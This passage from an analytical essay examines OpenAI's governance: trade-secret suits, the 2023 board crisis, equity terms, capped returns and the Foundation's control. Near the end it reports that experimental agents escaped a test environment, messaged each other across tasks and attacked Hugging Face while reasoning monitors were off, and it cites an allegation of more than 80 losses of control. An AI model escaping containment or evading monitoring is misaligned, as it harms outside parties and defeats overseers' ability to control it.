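The claim would have failed even if xAI had proved that the interviewers knew. xAI alleged only that OpenAI had heard the secrets, not that it had used or shared them, and Lin held that "acquiring" a secret requires some active effort to get it.

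The dismissal leaves open whether Li shared secrets with OpenAI. When asked about this in the other lawsuit, he invoked his right against self-incrimination. Lin said that even if he had shared them, his silence was not evidence of what OpenAI knew.

Her reasoning is fairly hard on employers who lose staff. xAI needed the power to demand documents to find out what went on inside OpenAI, but in this case it could not get that power without first alleging facts about what went on there. If the case had gone further, xAI would have faced the problem that gives Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* its title. It is difficult to prove that a rival used a stolen secret to build a model, because the finished weights do not normally reveal how they were produced.

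But the opposite rule would probably be worse. If employers were liable merely for hiring someone who knows a former employer's secrets, no laboratory could safely hire an experienced researcher, and California would in effect have restored non-competes. A former employer can still win by showing that the new one asked for the secrets, knowingly took them, or used them. A clear and credible warning helps, because a company that keeps using a secret after being warned can no longer plead ignorance.

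In July, xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Apple alleges that they took part in a coordinated scheme to use its secrets to speed up OpenAI's first consumer devices. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple and helped start io, which OpenAI bought in 2025. OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations.

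Apple's claim avoids one weakness of xAI's, which is that Li's alleged disclosure took place before he started work at OpenAI. If Apple can prove that Tan or Liu used its secrets while designing products for OpenAI, OpenAI could be liable for what they did in their jobs.

Apple has already won some protection. In August it asked for a preliminary injunction, and the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant one (AppleInsider, 2026, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets it seemingly admits*). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to have specialists copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for inspection (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). A company can make such a promise without admitting that it has the information, though AppleInsider's headline treats this one as close to a confession.

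On 14 October OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple, alleging that an employee who had returned to Apple sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to his personal accounts. According to press reports collected in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026), Apple answered that it had looked for OpenAI's information, found none, and asked for details so it could keep looking.

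OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. It now suggests that the employee, who stayed for six months, may have joined to steal the documents, and it accuses Apple of pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI. OpenAI also says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, and that Apple makes a clean departure difficult by encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple denies using the employee to get OpenAI's information and calls the counterclaims a distraction. No court has decided whether either company misappropriated anything.

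OpenAI now has to overcome the kind of argument it won with in June. Files in a former employee's personal account do not show that Apple asked for, knew about or used them. Lin's ruling does not bind other judges, but Apple will presumably cite it.

### Buying the people and a licence

A large company that wants a start-up's technology and its best staff can avoid most of these disputes by paying to license the technology and hiring the start-up's leaders, leaving the start-up to carry on without them. The licence removes most of the risk of a trade-secret claim. Because the buyer takes no ownership of the start-up, it may also avoid the delay of a merger review, though Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff in 2024 as a merger before clearing it.

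Google made such a deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, which sold an AI coding tool. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the purchase collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's licence from OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 researchers and engineers.

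| Group | What it reportedly received |
|---|---|
| Windsurf's investors | About $1.2 billion, roughly five times what they had put in |
| The founders and staff whom Google hired | About $1.2 billion in pay, much of it for the two founders |
| About 250 remaining employees | Often nothing at first; Windsurf kept its product, its customers and more than $100 million |

The pay averages around $30 million for each person Google hired, though individual amounts differ widely. The employees Google did not hire had worked for shares in a company that had just lost its leaders. Three days later, another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf and promised every employee a share of the proceeds, although nothing in Google's deal required this.

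If a charity made a similar deal, it would have to keep the licence fee rather than distribute it. But the nondistribution constraint limits only what the charity pays its people, not what Google pays them after they resign. Researchers could therefore still become rich by leaving together, even though they could never sell shares in the charity. A buyer that already held a licence would not need to pay the charity anything.

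### Five days in November 2023

Microsoft was in that position when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Four of the nonprofit board's six members (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) voted to remove him as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They were entitled to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company and investors had no vote. The investors' own agreement warned them that the mission came before profit. The board announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned the same day.

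On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, publicly offered to match their pay. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

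The directors' defeat was partial. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not initially get seats, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales suggest how a board can have every legal right and still lose. Grossman, Hart and Moore had traced power to the ownership of assets. Rajan and Zingales added a second source, access, by which they meant the ability to use, or work with, a resource that the business depends on. An employee with access to a laboratory's models and researchers can make herself valuable by learning to work with them, and because that value belongs to her, she can take it with her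 if she leaves.

Zingales later illustrated the idea with the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. Its shareholders forced out the chairman, Maurice Saatchi, in the mid-1990s. He started a new agency with several senior colleagues and soon won some of the old one's largest accounts. The shareholders still owned the old agency, but it was worth much less.

OpenAI's directors controlled the code, weights and contracts, which were worth far more with the staff than without them. An employee who left alone would have lost access to the models and her colleagues, so she had little power. Altman and Microsoft made it possible for the staff to leave together. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and supplied its compute, so the staff could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft.

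A charity's board, unlike an ordinary company's, can accept the ruin of its business if it cares only about its mission. The staff letter quoted the directors as having told OpenAI's leaders that this "would be consistent with the mission". The prospect of staff moving to Microsoft weakened that option too, because the work would then go on at the same speed with no charity in control of it, and the directors could have sacrificed OpenAI for very little gain in safety.

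### Loyalty, distrust and money

Many of the employees liked Altman, who had raised the money for their work and recruited some of them himself. Many also distrusted the board, which gave them almost no reasons for firing Altman and installed two interim chief executives in three days. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, so the directors seem to have prepared poorly for the reaction.

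The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the press reported that employees could sell around $1 billion worth. That is about $1.3 million per employee on average, though the amounts varied widely. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

The number of signatures is not evidence of which motive mattered most. An employee with no opinion about Altman might own $1.3 million of shares. If most of her colleagues left, the shares would be nearly worthless whether or not she stayed, so once several hundred people had signed, her best option would be to sign too and hope the board gave in. Somebody who cared only about OpenAI's research would reason the same way. Toner said in 2024 that employees had been led to believe they must choose between Altman's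 immediate return and the destruction of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

Money probably explains why so few employees held out, and the board's silence explains why the revolt started so fast. The effect of loyalty is harder to separate from these. Employees told reporters afterwards that they had not really wanted to work at Microsoft, which suggests that for many of them the threat to move there was mainly a way to get the old OpenAI back. If the board had given staff a detailed explanation on the first day and they had still revolted, distrust of the board would look much less important.

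### Shares and silence

The shares also affect less dramatic decisions. Suppose a safety researcher owns $2 million of shares and thinks her laboratory should delay a model by six months. If the delay would cut the company's value by 10%, it would cost her $200,000. She may recommend it anyway, and her shares also give her some reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company. But other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, while she would bear the whole $200,000 loss from a delay. A laboratory that pays in shares gives all its staff this conflict of interest, including those responsible for objecting to unsafe releases.

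In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had also used shares to keep former employees quiet. Departing staff had 60 days to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company, and from mentioning that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude them from future share sales, which is nearly as bad in an unlisted company, where the employee may have no other way to sell.

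Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed by the provision, that he had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and Altman's signature. OpenAI removed the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

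Such terms work even if nobody has lost any shares, because the possibility of losing them is enough to keep people quiet. This matters more at a laboratory with a charitable mission than at an ordinary company, because hardly anyone can sue to enforce the mission, and former employees are among the few outsiders who know whether the organisation keeps its promises.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. But a laboratory can take serious risks without breaking any law. A California statute in force since January 2026 covers some of these risks by protecting certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. Neither law gives a former employee a general right to tell the public that a laboratory has drifted from its mission.

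In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to its mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used this control as a selling point when recruiting. The judge refused to accept the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her explanation that the brief made factual assertions and did "not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she then had to decide.

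She refused on procedural grounds and made no finding about whether the former employees were right. Their account was relevant to a question donor law leaves out. Some people may have accepted lower pay, or turned down a rival's offer, because they believed a charity would stay in charge. They would have given something up for the mission, much as a donor does, but would probably struggle to persuade a court that their lost pay was a gift with conditions.

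When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, it attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, so the brief's influence is uncertain. Because the twelve had already left, they couldn't threaten to resign as the staff had in 2023.

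## Capped returns and the value of the charity's share

In OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation, its nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors but gave up its claim to most of the profits if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. It had been entitled to everything left after investors and employees received fixed maximum amounts, and it exchanged that right for 26% of the shares and the possibility of more later. One critic calls this potentially the largest theft in human history, while OpenAI says it made the charity one of the best funded in the world. Even if OpenAI is right, the charity could have received less than its old claim was worth.

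### How the caps worked

When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit subsidiary, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. It predicted that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit.

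Microsoft was not part of that first round (Fortune, 2019). The three caps on its returns totalled $92 billion, on investments of $13 billion. According to the court order on FindLaw, the largest cap, $60 billion, would grow by 20% a year from January 2025. At that rate it would have doubled in about four years and passed $370 billion after ten increases. An online post, *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, cites 2023 press reports of a 20% annual increase, without limiting it to Microsoft, and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

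A cap that grows this fast does little to restrict a patient investor. Suppose an investor values $110 next year the same as $100 today. If his cap rises from $100 to $120 over the year, it becomes more generous even after allowing for the wait. The charity must then wait for investors to receive more before it gets its share. By 2025 its claim was therefore weaker than the 2019 announcement suggested.

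### Comparing the old claim with the new shares

Let V be all the profit that OpenAI ever distributes, in billions of dollars. The 2019 caps came to more than $250 billion. Taking the figure as exactly 250, the charity receives:

- under the old caps: max(0, V – 250)
- with 26% of the shares: 0.26V

The two are equal when V – 250 = 0.26V, which gives V = 250/0.74, or about $338 billion. If the caps added up to $500 billion instead, the two would be equal at 500/0.74, or about $676 billion.

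| Total profit, V | Charity's residual, caps of $250bn | Charity's residual, caps of $500bn | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $0 | $0 | $52bn |
| $338bn | $88bn | $0 | $88bn |
| $500bn | $250bn | $0 | $130bn |
| $676bn | $426bn | $176bn | $176bn |
| $1,000bn | $750bn | $500bn | $260bn |

The charity gains from the exchange if OpenAI does moderately well and loses if it does extremely well. The result depends heavily on the level of the caps, and caps of $500 billion are plausible. If the whole $250 billion had grown by 20% a year, it would have passed $500 billion after four increases.

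This comparison does not account for when the charity is paid. Suppose OpenAI distributes $50 billion a year for 20 years, or $1 trillion in total. If investors' returns are capped at $250 billion in total, the charity receives nothing for five years and then $50 billion a year for the other 15. With 26% of the shares, it receives $13 billion a year from the start. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the capped arrangement is worth $236 billion to it today and the shares $111 billion. At 30%, which is closer to the return investors in risky start-ups want, the figures are $44 billion and $43 billion. The delay could have been longer, because OpenAI had told its investors that it might reinvest all its cash and never pay out a profit.

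The formula also leaves out a capped stake that the nonprofit held in addition to the residual. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit received this stake for the assets it transferred in 2019, but OpenAI did not give the stake's size. If the nonprofit owned a tenth of the capped interests, it would have received up to $25 billion before the residual began, and the crossing point would fall from $338 billion to about $304 billion.

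If OpenAI Group sells new shares that make up a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake falls from 26% to 23.4%. Under the old design, new investors would have had their own caps, and the charity would have had to wait for their returns to reach those caps too.

The best financial argument for the exchange is that ordinary shares would help OpenAI raise more money and earn more with it, but the increase would have to be large for the charity to be no worse off. If OpenAI had distributed $500 billion under the old caps, the charity would have received $250 billion. With 26% of the shares, the charity would receive the same amount only if OpenAI distributed about $962 billion.

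### An option on extreme success

The charity's old claim resembled a call option, the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. The option's owner gains if the thing becomes worth more than that price and can ignore the option otherwise. The charity's claim was like an option on all of OpenAI's profits at a price of $250 billion, except that the charity never had to pay that price itself.

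Options become more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain. Suppose OpenAI can follow a safe plan that will certainly produce $250 billion of profit, or take a gamble with equal chances of producing $450 billion and nothing. The gamble's average profit is lower, at $225 billion. But the old claim pays nothing under the safe plan and an average of $100 billion under the gamble. The 26% share pays $65 billion under the safe plan and an average of $58.5 billion under the gamble.

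The old claim therefore gave the charity a financial reason to prefer risk, which is awkward for an organisation whose purpose includes safety. Its directors had a duty to put the mission first, but they have the same duty when the charity holds ordinary shares, and in this example the shares make the safer choice pay better.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares in the future. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives. A tenfold rise requires growth of about 16.6% a year. It would increase the company's value from about $500 billion to at least $5 trillion, and more if the company had issued new shares in the meantime.

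The warrant restores some of the charity's claim on extreme success, but it starts to pay at a much higher level than the old residual did. If OpenAI were worth $3 trillion, the warrant would pay nothing. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could produce, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the old claim it replaces.

### The price of control and Musk's offer

Control has value apart from any share of the profits. Buyers of listed companies commonly pay 20% to 40% above the market price to get it. Control also protected the charity's old claim, since its board could refuse to admit new investors whose claims would rank ahead of the charity's. A charity with a mission may value the power to delay a dangerous model more than any sum a buyer would offer.

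Musk offered to buy the nonprofit's control and its financial claim together. On 10 February 2025 his lawyer, Marc Toberoff (2025), sent the nonprofit's board a letter of intent from a group of investors that included xAI. They offered about $97.4 billion in cash for all the nonprofit's assets, assuming that OpenAI's public statements about its complete control of its subsidiaries were accurate.

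The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Metz (2025) reported that its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the offer Musk's attempt to disrupt his competition. OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the proposal was not in the best interests of the mission, according to AP News' *OpenAI board unanimously rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 billion proposal* (2025). In its later letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI argued that the price would have been irrelevant even if the offer had been genuine, because the nonprofit was not giving up control.

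The offer was 62% of the $157 billion at which investors had valued the company four months earlier. That suggests the charity's old claim and control were together worth much more than 26% of the company. But the offer is weak evidence of a market price, because the letter did not commit the bidders to buy anything and they could withdraw if they disliked what they found in OpenAI's books. Musk's lawyers also said he would drop the bid if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan.

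The board had a good reason to refuse at any price, because a charity that exists to make AGI benefit everyone cannot easily buy back its influence over AGI after selling it to a competitor. But $97.4 billion in cash would have supported about $4.9 billion of grants a year at the usual 5% payout rate, whether or not OpenAI succeeded, so a charity with a different mission, such as curing disease, might reasonably have taken the money.

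### $167 billion on paper

By the end of 2025, the exchange had left the Foundation with about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report of these figures, based on the Foundation's 2025 tax return, which the newspaper obtained. The Foundation had more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

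The charity had begun the year with about $14 million on hand, but that figure evidently leaves out the capped and residual claims it already owned, so it did not become $167 billion richer in twelve months.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. It gave less in 2024, when its tax return listed about $7.6 million of grants under its main programme. It announced plans to spend $1 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

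A private foundation with $167 billion of investments would normally have to pay out about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has no such minimum because it still counts as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks, but Taylor gave no deadline when he announced the commitment, which would take 25 years to meet at $1 billion a year.

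The Foundation cannot spend its shares. OpenAI Group is losing money and is unlikely to pay dividends soon, so to make large grants the Foundation must sell shares, borrow against them or find other donors. It can sell ordinary shares without losing control, because its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of share, according to the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General. But it would need buyers for shares in an unlisted company, and it might have to compete for them with OpenAI Group, which is also trying to raise money. A stock-market listing would help. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, but the listing has not gone ahead.

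The Foundation's shares are also valued at prices set in much smaller sales. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a deal in which investors paid for less than 1% of the company. At that price, an undiluted 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though OpenAI has issued new shares since the exchange and the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen. Nobody knows what price a quarter of the company would fetch. A fairly ordinary 20% fall from the stake's value at the end of 2025 would cost the Foundation $28 billion, more than the total it has promised to give.

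The $26.8 billion figure for rights to shares is even less certain, because it estimates what a 15-year option might be worth. Such estimates can change a company's accounts without any cash moving. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 included a $41.55 billion loss tied to changes in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability.

### Did the charity give away too much?

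Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimated that the exchange cost the nonprofit more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. In the simple formula, the charity's loss is 0.74V − 250, where V is OpenAI's total profits in billions of dollars. A loss of $250 billion requires total profits of about $676 billion, and a loss of $500 billion requires about $1 trillion. His estimate is reasonable for someone who expects OpenAI to be that profitable and gives little weight to delay or growing caps. OpenAI's leaders had predicted success on this scale.

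His better argument concerns existing investors. OpenAI removed the caps on their investments too, though it could have offered uncapped shares only to new investors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* valued the stake Microsoft received in October 2025 at $135 billion. Microsoft's original caps totalled $92 billion, or $104 billion after one 20% increase in the largest. So the stake was already worth more on paper than the most Microsoft could then have received under those caps, although the largest cap would have kept growing.

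In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI answered that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because the old structure did not offer ordinary shares. This explains why new investors needed better terms, but not why existing investors did. But Microsoft could withhold its agreement, and probably would not have helped new investors get uncapped shares while its own returns stayed capped. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI might have been trapped in this way, but thought OpenAI was responsible for getting into that position.

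OpenAI also denied that anybody had taken charitable assets. It says the nonprofit's assets were mainly its interests in the company, and that the nonprofit still holds such interests and uses them for its mission. That would fully answer the charge if the new interests were worth as much as the old ones. OpenAI says the board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, but OpenAI has not published the advisers' calculations.

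The two attorneys general had better information than the public. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among its three aims, and it had its own financial adviser. It did not object to the exchange, but its announcement did not include a valuation. California's attorney general agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. That agreement is conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all important facts, so California could reopen the question if OpenAI left any out.

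The attorneys general's decisions are decent evidence that the terms were within the range a professional adviser could defend. That range is probably wide, because a small change in the assumed chance of enormous profits greatly changes the value of the charity's old claim. No court has found that the exchange was a theft or that the price was fair.

### Hospitals and health insurers

American regulators had dealt with similar disputes in the 1990s, when many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations cited those cases in a petition to California's attorney general about OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the comparison failed because the nonprofit was not converting and would keep control, and because the cases relied on a statute about health facilities. The legal differences are real, but regulators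 in both industries had to decide what a charity should receive when private investors acquired a larger claim on its business.

Blue Cross of California is the closest parallel. In 1993 this nonprofit insurer moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Regulators at first did not require it to set money aside for charity. After consumer groups and legislators objected, it agreed in a 1996 settlement to give more than $3 billion to two new foundations. OpenAI later chose a former head of one of these foundations, the California Endowment, to advise on its own charitable work.

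The other foundation, the California HealthCare Foundation, received WellPoint shares and had to sell them gradually, passing most of the proceeds to the Endowment. The two foundations gave up control of the insurer but no longer depended on its success. The OpenAI Foundation has kept control, and nearly all its wealth is still in one company.

In 2001 the Maryland insurer CareFirst agreed to convert to a for-profit and sell itself to WellPoint for about $1.3 billion. It argued, much as OpenAI did, that it needed access to capital to compete. The state's insurance commissioner rejected the deal in 2003, finding that the price was too low and that the directors had not tried hard enough to get a better one. CareFirst remains a nonprofit insurer today. Building up reserves from premiums is easier than paying for frontier models, so CareFirst's survival is weak evidence that OpenAI could have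 done without investors. But the case is a good reason to distrust a price that only the managers and the buyer have negotiated.

Studies of hospitals that converted to for-profit status have found mixed results. Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan, in *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (2002), found that patient deaths rose in the first year or two after conversion, while profits increased and staffing fell. The effect on quality was much smaller after that. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals improved their finances more, but they found no difference in death rates or in the proportion of poor patients treated.

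The later study is larger and more reassuring, though both cover hospitals whose new owners had the usual powers of ownership. OpenAI's charity still appoints the directors, which should reduce the danger if it uses that power. But the risks an AI laboratory takes with an unreleased model are much harder to measure than patient deaths, so a decline in OpenAI's standards could go unnoticed for longer.

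When health insurers convert to for-profit status, the effect on premiums seems to depend on competition. Leemore Dafny, in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019), studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield conversions in 11 states. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums. She found no such increase where its share was small, presumably because customers could go elsewhere.

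## Whether a charity can control the company it owns

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave up its claim on most of OpenAI's future profits, but it kept the legal power to choose the company's directors and stop unsafe releases. A board may be unable to use such powers in practice. The nonprofit's directors had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned five days later.

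### Formal and real control

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal control, the legal right to decide, from real control, the actual power to determine what happens. In their model, an owner has formal control and a manager proposes projects. Some possible projects are disastrous, so neither would pick one without knowing more about it. The owner investigates, and with probability E she learns enough to choose for herself. If she learns nothing, she approves the manager's proposal if he has one, which happens with probability e.

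The owner therefore makes the choice in a share E of cases and the manager in a share (1 – E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, she chooses 20% of the time and he chooses 72%, although she could legally overrule him every time. If she hires advisers who raise E to 0.6, she chooses 60% of the time and he chooses 36%. However, a manager who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. A charity might accept that drawback in safety decisions, where missing a danger is worse than missing an opportunity.

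The owner's ignorance does little harm if she and the manager want the same things. A charity that controls an investor-funded company should expect to disagree with its managers sometimes. When it does, its board needs independence from the managers and a willingness to make decisions that cost the company money, as well as information.

### The terms of October 2025

The Foundation's formal control comes from OpenAI Group's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and also let it remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Other shareholders owned 74% of the company in October 2025. If every share has one vote, holders of about 90% of those shares would have to agree to remove a director without the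 Foundation's support. They could use that vote to punish a director who put the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The memorandum with the California Attorney General lists six kinds of action that need the Foundation's written approval:

- changing the company's governance guidelines
- changing its mission
- merging the company or selling its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
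- creating most other kinds of share that can vote for directors
- changing the charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The company can set prices, borrow money and lobby governments without asking.

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This replaces the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance several interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models, and can halt a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board when OpenAI (2024) created it, and Altman was then a member. Its current chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe all of the company's board meetings.

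The scope of these powers is uncertain because OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. It also has not published the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not start until he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give him a veto, so if he objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court, preferably before the deal closes.

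### Promises due within a year

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it is supposed to control. They have duties to the public as Foundation directors and to shareholders, among others, as company directors. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on its board.

OpenAI met this deadline seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Under California's text, "at least one current NFP director" must serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. In the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the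 requirement is only that two directors not sit on both boards. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but it notes that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both.

Christiano seems unlikely to stay quiet on the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

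Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the other promises in September, about a month before the first anniversary.

| Promise | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A fully public report on the mission at least once a year | None published yet |
| Staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs | Contract not public; no known staff for overseeing the company |
| Audit, pay and nominations committees made up of independent directors | No public confirmation that they existed |
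| Yearly training on their duties for directors who sit on both boards | No public confirmation |

The agreements with the attorneys general require the public report. Claims Journal (2026) describes it as a requirement for every public benefit corporation, but Delaware's statute requires a report only to shareholders.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. In July 2026, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Their banks are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card* alleges a pattern of self-dealing and cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. These interests do not prove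 that any contract was bad for OpenAI, but a director whose wealth depends on the company's spending is poorly placed to tell it to slow down.

### What the safety committee knew

The best evidence that the committee has some real control is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He also said nobody had resisted. It is hard to tell whether the delays harmed OpenAI much without knowing which models were delayed or for how long.

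The committee's limits became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but they did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. The systems that normally monitor a model's reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were behind the attack.

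The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could probably have ordered the tests to stop. But neither the committee nor management had recognised the danger. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E and e were both low. *Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. A few full-time investigators with access to incident reports would probably increase the committee's real control more than any new legal power would.

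At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean little. Still, the attorneys general kept the committee inside the Foundation because they did not want to leave safety to the company alone.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI put growth before safety, and that it obstructed his investigation. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether his allegations are true.

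Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those claims may be easier to prove than a breach of the memorandum's safety rule, for which he would need evidence of what the directors considered when making decisions. The suit shows that an attorney general is willing to act against OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that the 2025 agreements work, because he could have brought the same claims without them.

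### Three decisions

The Foundation's formal control varies a great deal with the type of decision.

| Decision | What governs it | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
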